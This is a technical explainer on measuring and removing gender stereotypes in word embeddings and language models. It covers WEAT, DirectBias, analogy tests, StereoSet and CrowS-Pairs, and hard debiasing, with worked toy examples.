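# Debiasing word embeddings and language models: what each method removes and what it hides

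## How language systems learn stereotypes from text

Debiasing means altering a language system so that it stops linking words, or the people they describe, to a social group by stereotype. The best-studied case is gender in English. Search engines, translation programs and chatbots learn about words from very large collections of human writing. Stereotypes in that writing enter the system when it turns text into numbers, which place "nurse" nearer to "she" and "engineer" nearer to "he". Since 2016, researchers have proposed many ways to weaken such associations, but other researchers have often found that the associations remain.

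### From neighbouring words to vectors

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. This list is called a vector and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Embeddings build on the observation, made by linguists in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar sentences.

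Counting is the simplest way to turn this into numbers. In the textbook's counts from Wikipedia, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice, so on those three neighbours "cherry" is the vector (442, 8, 2). "Digital" is (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" is (5, 3982, 3325). The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is cosine similarity. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the dot product, and then divides by the length of each vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries):

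cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Dividing by the vectors' lengths removes the advantage of frequent words, which have large counts everywhere. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. "Information" scores 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

The embeddings people use in practice are shorter, with 50 to 1,000 entries per word, and a program learns them by prediction. In word2vec, a widely used family of such programs, every word starts with a random vector. When the program reads "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", it pairs "apricot" with each of its four neighbours and with a few randomly drawn words, such as "aardvark". For each pair, it computes the probability that the two words are real neighbours by taking the dot product of their vectors and mapping it to a value between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the vectors slightly,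 moving "apricot" and "jam" closer together and "apricot" and "aardvark" further apart. After training, the predictions are no longer needed, and the vectors are kept as the embeddings.

This procedure can place two words close together even if they never appear side by side. "Wrote" and "said" rarely do, but they have similar neighbours, and training pulls both toward those neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin call this second-order co-occurrence, as opposed to the first-order kind that links "wrote" with "book". This matters for stereotypes because a job title that often appears among words that also surround "she" and "her" will move toward those pronouns, even if no writer states that women do the job.

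Any vector g of length 1 defines a direction. The dot product w · g measures how far a word's vector w extends in that direction, and (w · g)g is the projection of w onto g, the part of w that lies along g. The rest of w is perpendicular to g. If w is (0.6, 0.8) and g is (1, 0), the projection is (0.6, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0.8).

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a rough gender direction, the line along which gendered word pairs differ. Combining several pairs makes it steadier. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) projected job titles onto this direction in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian lay furthest toward "she", while maestro, skipper, protégé and philosopher lay furthest toward "he". American crowdworkers rated the same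 titles for gender stereotype, and their ratings correlated moderately with the projections (rank correlation 0.51).

### How a language model differs

An embedding has a single vector for "mouse", whether the text is about rodents or computers. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, computes a new vector for each word at each of its layers of calculation, based on the word's context. "Nurse" gets different vectors, called internal representations, in "he works as a nurse" and "she works as a nurse", so the strength of a gender association can change from sentence to sentence. There is also no single table of vectors to inspect, because a stereotype may appear in the internal representations, in the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or in the text it writes.

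Language models are trained in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict words across an enormous body of text. The correct words are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. OLMo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model as it stands after each stage. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) lists four versions: the base model after pretraining, a version after supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million instructions and responses, a version after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and a final version after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

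### Associations that match those of people

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) is the clearest demonstration that word vectors pick up human stereotypes from ordinary text. Its method adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two buttons. People press faster when a button groups things they already associate, such as flowers and pleasant words. The paper's Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, comparing how close two sets of words lie to two sets of attribute words. Caliskan and colleagues ran it on GloVe, a pretrained embedding built from 840 billion words of web text.

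The embedding reproduced the human results. Men's names lay nearer to career words and women's names nearer to family words, with an effect size of 1.81, compared with 0.72 in the psychologists' study of people. Female terms leaned toward the arts and male terms toward mathematics, with an effect size of 1.06, compared with 0.82 for 28,108 people who had taken the test online. Caliskan and colleagues warn that the two kinds of effect size do not mean the same thing, since the "subjects" of their test are words, so the larger figures do not show that the embedding is more prejudiced than people. Their argument depends instead on the results agreeing in direction across a range of associations. Flowers came out more pleasant than insects, and European-American names more pleasant than African-American ones. The learning procedure treats harmless and harmful associations alike.

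Their other main finding was that the embedding reflects facts about the world. For 50 occupation words, they measured how much closer each lay to female words than to male words, and compared the result with the percentage of women in that job in 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, the same method gave a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 census. The embedding picked up much of this information from the way people write, without being given the labour or census data.

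The consequences were visible in Google Translate. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and at the time Google Translate turned a pair of Turkish sentences about a doctor and a nurse into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Across the 50 occupations, the gender association of the word vector almost perfectly predicted the pronoun in the translation.

A correlation of 0.90 does not rule out distortion, since it would be just as high if every association were twice as strong as the labour figures warrant. Jurafsky and Martin cite later work that found such exaggeration, with gendered terms becoming more gendered in an embedding than in its source text and biases exceeding the gaps in actual employment.

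Language models that write about people show the same tendency. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four widely used models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 American occupations. For the most part, each model made one gender dominant in each occupation, and all four exaggerated the real skews. A system can do this even if its information about the labour market is accurate. If 70% of the people in a job are women and the system always gives the most likely answer, it will produce 100% women.

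Later training can also make a model write about women more often without removing its occupational stereotypes. Gadhia and colleagues asked each version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 for stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and 3.14 times after the last training stage. By then, women were overrepresented relative to US labour statistics in all but the most male-dominated jobs, yet the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. The fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female than male words, too small a surplus to explain the shift, so counting gendered words in training data is evidently a poor way to predict what a model will do.

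### Definitions, statistics and stereotypes

A word can end up near "she" for three reasons. It may be female by definition, like "mother", and a system that lost this association would represent English less accurately. Bolukbasi and colleagues separate gender-specific words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", from words that are neutral by definition, such as "flight attendant" and "shoes". A neutral word can also be near "she" because of an accurate statistic, as "nurse" is in a country where most nurses are women. The third reason, which also applies to neutral words, is a stereotype, a generalisation that many people share and that may exaggerate the facts or have no basis in them.

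Telling a statistic from a stereotype requires evidence from outside the text, and good evidence is rare. Age is an unusually clear case. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, note that the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and working men, yet online pictures and text present women as younger. They measured 3,495 social categories in GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, and found that categories more strongly associated with men were also associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. When they had ChatGPT write résumés under men's and women's names, the women were 1.6 years younger and had almost a year less experience. But the GPT-2 associations also partly predicted real census ages, so they contained both accurate information and distortion, and the vectors alone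 can't be used to separate the two.

Even text written by many people distorts the world, partly because of reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred nearly four times as often as "breathed". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States in 2006 motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes once every 80 million. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know and dwell on what is interesting, so they are more likely to mention that a man has one leg than that he has two.

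Writers show the same habit with gender, mentioning it when it is unexpected. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and that "female quarterback" far outnumbers "male quarterback". Counting only these pairs would make nurses appear more male than quarterbacks. In the embedding, however, the vector for "nurse" lay closer to "female" than to "male". Bolukbasi and colleagues credit second-order learning, which draws on all the words that surround "nurse" and so depends less on the phrase "male nurse".

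*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) examined reporting bias using the typical colours of objects, which writers seldom state. Earlier work had repeatedly found that smaller language models amplify reporting bias, but the paper's results suggest that very large ones overcome some kinds of it. The result may not carry over to gender. It does suggest that the same text can leave different distortions in different systems, so one cannot determine a model's bias from its training data alone. Whether a system should reproduce accurate statistics is a separate, normative question.

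### Direct and indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues also distinguished direct from indirect bias, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Direct bias is an association between a word that is gender-neutral by definition and explicitly gendered words. For example, "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than to "man". Closeness to "woman" alone would show little, because nurses are people and the word lies fairly close to "man" as well.

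Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that arises from a gender stereotype they share. In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". Neither sport has much to do with the job, but "softball" and "receptionist" are both associated with women. To estimate how much of a word pair's similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured it before and after removing the words' projections on the gender direction. Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". For "pitcher" and "softball" the figure was −1%, which makes sense because pitcher is a position in softball.

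The estimate assumes that the gender direction captures all of gender, which may not be true. It is also hard to say in general which links between words are illegitimate. For example, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male in the embedding, but they would be related even if neither did.

Indirect bias is harder to notice than a sexist analogy and may be more harmful. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, give the example of a program that learns to sort résumés from a company's past, biased decisions. Its input may not include the applicant's gender or a word like "she". But if it learns to mark down some terms typical of women's résumés, it can also penalize other terms with nearby vectors, as "nurse" is near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

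### Where one can intervene

Stereotypes pass from text into a trained system and its vectors, and one can try to stop them at any of these points. Someone who has only a finished embedding can change its vectors, and the same approach extends to the internal representations of a language model. This takes little computation and needs no access to the original text. Changing the text before training addresses stereotypes closer to their source, but it means training the system on the altered text. The third option is to train an existing model further, which requires access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a choice of what the new examples should teach.

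## Measuring stereotyped associations

A bias score taken after debiasing means little without an earlier score on the same words and settings. The most common measures are intrinsic, meaning researchers compute them from a model's vectors or word probabilities. Extrinsic measures, which are based on what a system writes or decides in a task, can give different results.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

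WEAT, which Caliskan and colleagues used to compare an embedding with human subjects, needs four lists of words. Lists X and Y contain the target words, and lists A and B contain the attributes to compare them with. In their career and family test, the targets were eight men's names, such as John and Paul, and eight women's names, such as Amy and Joan. The attributes were eight career words and eight family words. Each target word w gets a score, its average cosine similarity with the words in A minus its average similarity with the words in B:

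s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y.

A toy embedding with six words and three dimensions shows the arithmetic. The first coordinate represents gender, the second represents contexts that go with gender in text, and the third represents everything else. All the vectors have length 1, so cosine similarity is the dot product.

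| Word | Vector | Similarity with "she" | Similarity with "he" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | (1, 0, 0) | | | |
| he | (−1, 0, 0) | | | |
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| engineer | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1.2 |

With "nurse" and "receptionist" as X, "engineer" and "captain" as Y, "she" as A and "he" as B, the statistic is 2.4 − (−2.4) = 4.8.

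This number grows with the length of the word lists, so Caliskan and colleagues also report an effect size, which is the mean score in X minus the mean score in Y, divided by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores. In the toy example, the means differ by 2.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, which gives an effect size of 2, the maximum for sets of equal size. This calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words. Dividing by one less, as some software does, gives 1.73.

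The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strongly gendered the words are. Suppose a treatment removes nine-tenths of the gender component of all four job words, shrinking that coordinate from 0.6 to 0.06, and stretches the other coordinates to keep the length at 1. The scores fall to plus or minus 0.12 and the statistic to 0.48, but the standard deviation shrinks too, and the effect size is still 2. It therefore makes sense to record the individual word scores as well, before and after treatment.

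The last part of WEAT is a permutation test, which estimates how easily chance could produce the result. The test pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and finds the share of splits whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. Four words allow six splits. One gives 4.8, one gives −4.8 and the other four give 0, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is well above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the effect size is as large as it can be. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also notes that a large WEAT effect size does not guarantee significance. With eight names on each side there are 12,870 splits, and Caliskan and colleagues found a p-value below 0.001 for career and family.

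Results also depend on the word lists. *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods* reports three versions of the mathematics and arts test on one Icelandic embedding. The first gave an effect size of 0.02 and no sign of bias, while the other two gave about 0.9 and statistically significant bias. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) cautions that an effect size may be an artifact of how word vectors are distributed, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. These problems make the exact size of a WEAT result harder to trust than its direction, but they don't overturn the original finding. Caliskan and colleagues repeated all their tests on a word2vec embedding of Google News and again found large, significant effects.

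### DirectBias and the meaning of zero

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured direct bias without sorting the job words into two groups. Their measure needs a gender direction g and a list N of words that ought to be neutral in the application at hand:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the measure is the average size of the words' gender components, which is 0.6 for the four toy jobs. With c = 0, every word with a gender component counts as 1, however small the component. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this setting for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable.

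DirectBias with c = 1 was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. Randomly oriented vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. This is only a rough comparison, because real word vectors are not spread evenly, but it suggests that the typical occupation was not far above chance. Extreme cases, such as "homemaker" and "maestro", were well above the average.

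A score of zero on either measure doesn't rule out stereotyped associations. WEAT averages over words, so if "nurse" leaned toward "she" and "receptionist" leaned equally far toward "he", the two would cancel. DirectBias prevents this by using absolute values. Neither measure covers words outside its lists or detects anything off the gender direction. In the toy embedding, the second coordinate of both "she" and "he" is 0, so the job words' second coordinates don't affect their scores. If the gender coordinate of every job became 0, DirectBias and the WEAT statistic would also be 0. (The effect size would be undefined, because it would be 0 divided by 0.) Yet nurse and receptionist would still lie on one side of the second axis, and engineer and captain on the other. Detecting this remaining separation requires other tests, which check whether words still cluster by stereotype or whether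 a classifier can still sort them.

### Analogies

The best-known evidence of bias in embeddings comes from analogy puzzles. To complete "man is to king as woman is to X", a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and finds the nearest word, "queen". The same procedure completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" with "homemaker", and Bolukbasi and colleagues used that analogy in the title of their paper.

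Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual analogy programs cannot return any of the three words in the question. This is sensible for most analogies, since the four words should differ, but it rules out "doctor", the natural unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to X". When they removed this restriction and tested the Google News embedding, the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". For "he is to doctor as she is to X", it changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

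Analogy puzzles are a poor test of gender bias, whether or not the program may repeat a word from the question. On a standard set of analogies with known answers, allowing repeats cut the usual method's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the program gave answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". Answering "king" there doesn't show that the embedding ignores gender, and neither does completing "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor".

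Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a more systematic procedure, which starts from only "she" and "he" and searches for pairs of words that differ in the same direction and lie within a set distance of each other. Ten crowdworkers judged each of 150 pairs it produced. At least five rated the pair a stereotype in 29 cases, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and appropriate in 72, such as "queen" and "king". This procedure leaves less room for a researcher to pick a leading question, but it still can't return "doctor" and "doctor", because a word paired with itself always scores zero. The results also depend on the vocabulary size and distance limit. With the original vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words and the original distance limit, Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" as the female counterpart of "doctor". A smaller vocabulary and a tighter limit gave "doctors". A vocabulary of 100,000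 words gave "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th by frequency and so was just outside the original vocabulary.

Researchers can also pick the answers they expect from an analogy query's results. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues, who ran a query backwards by mistake and still found a striking example among the top answers. Manzini and colleagues reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", when the embedding had produced the reverse. For an analogy in a later version of that paper, Nissim and colleagues found the reported word at position 7,172 on average, using the method that came closest to reproducing the results. They accept that embeddings contain human biases but object to using analogies to measure them. Anyone who does report analogies should at least list all the top answers.

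### From words to sentences

A language model has no fixed vector for each word, so WEAT needs adapting. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put the test words into deliberately bland sentences, such as "This is Katie." and "Adam is there.", and applied the WEAT formulas to the sentences' vectors. They ran this Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) on seven systems that turn sentences into vectors.

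Newer systems appeared less biased. On the sentence version of the career and family test, the effect size was 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors and 0.08, which was not significant, for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. But other results made May and colleagues doubt the test. Mathematics against arts and science against arts are nearly the same contrast, so their p-values should be similar. They were 0.00001 and 0.14 for BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 for OpenAI's first GPT model. The bland sentences may not have been as neutral as intended, or cosine similarity may be the wrong way to compare such vectors. May and colleagues conclude that, like WEAT, the test "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence".

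A later comparison supports their caution. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) ran six gender versions of SEAT on BERT and GPT-2 before any debiasing. The average effect size was 0.620 for BERT and 0.113 for GPT-2, which had no significant result on any of the six tests. On StereoSet, another benchmark, GPT-2 scored as slightly more stereotyped than BERT, at 62.65 against 60.28. A researcher using only SEAT might have concluded that GPT-2 needed no debiasing.

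### Stereotype scores

StereoSet and a similar benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, use the probabilities a model assigns to text instead of distances between vectors. The stereotype score is the percentage of test pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence, or the words that matter in it, a higher probability than the other version. Both benchmarks treat 50% as unbiased, though that choice is open to dispute.

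Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) had American crowdworkers write the 16,995 items in *StereoSet*, which cover gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option. For example, one item offers "soft", "determined" and "fish" to complete the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". In about half of the items, the options are whole sentences that might come next.

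The unrelated option is there because a model can score 50% by knowing nothing. Nadeem and colleagues therefore also compute a language modelling score, the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. They combine the two:

combined score = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

On the combined score, an ideal model gets 100, a model that picks at random gets 50, and one that always picks the stereotype gets 0. RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, had a stereotype score of 50.5, almost exactly the ideal of 50, but its language modelling score was only 68.2 because it often ranked meaningless options above meaningful ones. GPT-2 large had a stereotype score of 60.1 and a language modelling score of 88.3. The two models' combined scores were similar, at 67.5 and 70.5, but for quite different reasons. Across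 the models tested, better language modelling went with more stereotyping. A debiasing method can therefore bring a model's stereotype score closer to 50 merely by damaging the model, so researchers should always report the language modelling score alongside it.

An average stereotype score of 50 can also hide strong preferences in opposite directions. When Nadeem and colleagues combined several models into one, it scored 77.8 on items about mothers and 52.8 on items about grandfathers.

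*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words identifying a group. One pair is "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". Comparing the probabilities of "John" and "Shaniqua" directly would be misleading, because "John" is a more common name. Nangia and colleagues therefore leave the differing words in place, hide each shared word in turn, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden words. The sum measures how well the shared words, such as "football", fit with each name. BERT scored 60.5 over all nine types of bias, and a larger model, ALBERT, scored 67.0.

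Two CrowS-Pairs scores may not be comparable even for the same model, because the scoring method can differ. Meade and colleagues returned to comparing the probabilities of the differing words because they were worried that the original scoring was unreliable. Small changes in score may also be due to chance, since only 262 of the pairs concern gender. A model that chose at random would score between 44 and 56 about 95% of the time, and a two-point drop after debiasing amounts to about five pairs.

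### Faulty test pairs

A stereotype score also depends on whether each pair contrasts a stereotype with its absence. Blodgett and colleagues audited both benchmarks in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021) and found that many pairs do not. *WarBias* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark on displaced people and veterans, notes that the StereoSet sentence meant to counter a stereotype may negate it, state a fact, or say something irrelevant about the group.

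Even the examples that the benchmarks' creators chose to print have such problems. One CrowS-Pairs item on disability sets "Mentally ill people love to torture people" against "White people love to torture people", which switches from disability to race. Another contrasts people "from the Middle East" with people "from the Canada", and a model might favour the first sentence just because the second is ungrammatical. Nadeem and colleagues themselves mention the item "The chef made ___ food", where an ideal model would supposedly have no preference between "delicious" and "disgusting".

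When Nangia and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check samples from both benchmarks, the workers accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items. Agreement among crowdworkers evidently didn't keep out all the bad pairs. WarBias is stricter and builds each item around one claim from an explicit list of stereotypes, which specifies both the group and the association being tested. With the older benchmarks, reading the items whose results changed after debiasing is probably more informative than looking at the change in the total score.

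### Whether the scores measure bias

Recent work judges bias tests by standards from psychology, where researchers have long measured things they can't observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains convergent validity, which means that tests of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity, which means that a test can be distinguished from tests of other things. SEAT and StereoSet disagree over GPT-2, which counts against their convergent validity, and StereoSet's stereotype score is closely linked to plain language ability, which counts against its discriminant validity. *Taking a step back* (2026), a doctoral thesis, likewise treats bias as something each metric captures only indirectly, and uses this to explain why metrics disagree.

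Scores also shift with details that should not matter. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires on sexism and racism designed for people. Most models answered about as consistently as people when the wording changed, but less consistently when the order of the answer options was reversed. The scores also correlated weakly or even negatively with the models' behaviour in tasks. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) varied the setting of the test items and found that moving the date between 1990 and 2030 significantly changed how often every model chose the stereotype. The paper acknowledges that its test may measure knowledge of stereotypes rather than biased behaviour.

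Bias scores from before and after debiasing are comparable only if the test measures the same thing both times, a condition called measurement invariance. *Lost in Translation* (2026) applies this condition to bias tests in different languages, but debiasing can break it too. If a method uses "she" and "he" to decide what to remove, a WEAT run with those words will improve almost automatically. A fairer check uses gendered words and job titles that were not used in debiasing and were chosen before anyone looked at the results.

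## Removing a gender direction from word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues designed hard debiasing in 2016 for people who have a trained embedding and don't want to retrain it. The method finds a gender direction, sets the component of neutral words along that direction to zero, and then balances pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" around it. The researchers wanted to remove stereotypes while keeping the link between "father" and "man" and ordinary links such as those among football terms.

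### Finding the direction

No single pair of words gives a reliable gender direction, because words have other uses ("man" is also a verb, as in "man the station") and every vector contains some noise. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy, and female/male.

Bolukbasi and colleagues checked these pairs against human judgement. Crowdworkers listed words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are so by stereotype, such as "sewing". The researchers took 100 words of each kind and counted how many lay closer to the right member of each pair. Closeness to "she" or "he" matched the crowdworkers' judgement for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped words, and no pair scored below 75% on either list. The 92% and 89% figures are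 so similar that closeness to "she" or "he" evidently can't separate definitional words from stereotyped ones without other information.

To combine the pairs, Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Let a and b be the two vectors of a pair. Subtracting their average from each removes whatever the words share, such as the fact that mothers and fathers are both parents, and leaves half the difference between them, with opposite signs. The gender direction g is the vector of length 1 that makes the following sum over the ten pairs as large as possible:

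Σ ((a − b) · g)²

*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) reports that g accounts for about 60% of the variation among the ten differences in the Google News embedding. Ten random vectors have no such dominant direction, so Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that g captures most of what the pairs have in common.

### Deciding which words are neutral

Most words are gender-neutral, so it is easier to list the gender-specific ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched 26,377 words for those whose dictionary definitions contain terms such as "female", "man" or "husband", then checked the results by hand. They dropped "mating", whose definition mentions both sexes, and counted clothing as neutral because anyone can wear it. This left 218 gender-specific words. They trained a linear classifier on this list and ran it over the rest of the embedding's 3 million entries, which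 brought the total to 6,449. Hard debiasing treats every other word as neutral.

Bolukbasi and colleagues say that the choice of which words to exempt is subjective and should suit the application. Their list includes "beard", "feminism" and "ballerina", so these words keep their gender components. The classifier also makes errors. Its accuracy was about 95% when gender-specific and neutral words counted equally, but its F-score, which penalises both missing gender-specific words and wrongly flagging neutral ones, was only 0.63 out of 1. Gender-specific words make up less than 1% of the vocabulary, so flagging even a small share of the neutral words puts many wrong words on the list. Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated the step on two other embeddings and got 2,141 gender-specific words for one and 7,146 for the other.

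These errors can undo much of the method's benefit. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found entries such as "wolf cub" and "au lait" on the extended list. They tested the list on strongly gendered analogies in an embedding of Wikipedia. After debiasing, only 16.5% of the appropriate analogies still held, but 80.0% of the biased ones did.

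Ethayarajh and colleagues then kept the same projection but changed which words they debiased. They built a second direction from stereotyped pairs, such as "doctor" and "midwife", and debiased a word only if its component along this direction was larger than its component along the gender direction. With this rule, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones remained. In hard debiasing, the choice of words therefore probably deserves more attention than the algebra.

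### Neutralising and equalising

Neutralising subtracts a neutral word's projection on g and rescales the remainder to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

In the toy embedding from the discussion of WEAT, g is (1, 0, 0), so the subtraction sets the first coordinate to zero. Each job word's vector then has length 0.8, so rescaling divides it by 0.8.

| Word | Original vector | After subtraction | After rescaling |
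|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| engineer | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | (0, −0.8, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |

Every job word now has a similarity of 0 with both "she" and "he", so all the WEAT differences fall to 0. Rescaling also stretches what neutralising left in place, so the second coordinate of "nurse", which represents contexts associated with gender in text, grows from 0.8 to 1.

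Neutralising alone doesn't place a neutral word equally far from both members of every pair, because the members can differ in more than gender. In the Google News embedding, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is wider than for other pairs. If the toy embedding also includes "grandmother" as (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "grandfather" as (−0.6, 0, 0.8), the neutralised "nurse" has a similarity of 0.6 with "grandmother" and 0 with "grandfather".

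Equalising removes such differences. Let μ be the average of the pair's two vectors and ν the part of μ that is perpendicular to g. With a single gender direction, the new vectors are

ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

The two word vectors now differ only in the sign of their gender component, and the square root gives each a length of 1. In the example, μ is (0.1, 0.3, 0.4) and ν is (0, 0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. "Grandmother" becomes (0.87, 0.3, 0.4) and "grandfather" becomes (−0.87, 0.3, 0.4). "Nurse" has a similarity of 0.3 with both.

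The same thing happens with any neutral word n and any equalised pair. Write an equalised vector as e = ν + sg, where s is the positive or negative square root. Then

n · e = n · ν + s(n · g) = n · ν

because neutralising has made n · g zero. The sign s has dropped out, so both members of the pair have the same similarity with n. Since n and e both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2(n · ν), which is also the same for both.

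The word that lies further toward the female end gets the plus sign. Comparing each word with its partner rather than with zero matters because "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of zero in the Google News embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "male nurse" may explain this. If the method had stretched each word's own gender component instead, the two words would have ended up with the same vector.

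### Choices within the method

Equalising is optional, and it can remove information that a language model needs. For example, "to grandfather a regulation" is an English phrase and "to grandmother a regulation" is not, so a model should give them different probabilities. The benefit of equalising is also uncertain. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, compared the full procedure with neutralising every word, including the gendered ones. On the Google News embedding, the WEAT effect size for career and family fell from 1.62 to 1.30 with the full procedure and to 1.33 with neutralising alone. For mathematics and arts, the full procedure reversed the association to −1.17, further from zero than the −0.54 from neutralising alone.

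The guarantee of equal distance covers only the 52 pairs on the list. This helps explain why debiasing has so little effect on the career and family test, which represents gender by first names. Hall Maudslay and colleagues added 2,500 pairs of first names to the list for an embedding trained on Wikipedia. The test's effect size was originally 1.88, and it fell to 1.67 after debiasing without the names and to 0.85 with them.

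Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a softer version for people who want to preserve more of the original embedding. Soft debiasing looks for a single linear transformation T, to apply to every word, that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²

W holds all the word vectors as columns, and N holds the neutral ones. The first term penalises changes to the embedding by summing the squared changes in the dot products between words. The second penalises any gender component left in the neutral words. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and a very large λ gives the same result as neutralising. With λ = 0.2, soft debiasing removed less gender bias than the hard method. It scored 0.1 points higher on one of three quality tests and no higher on the other two, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer it.

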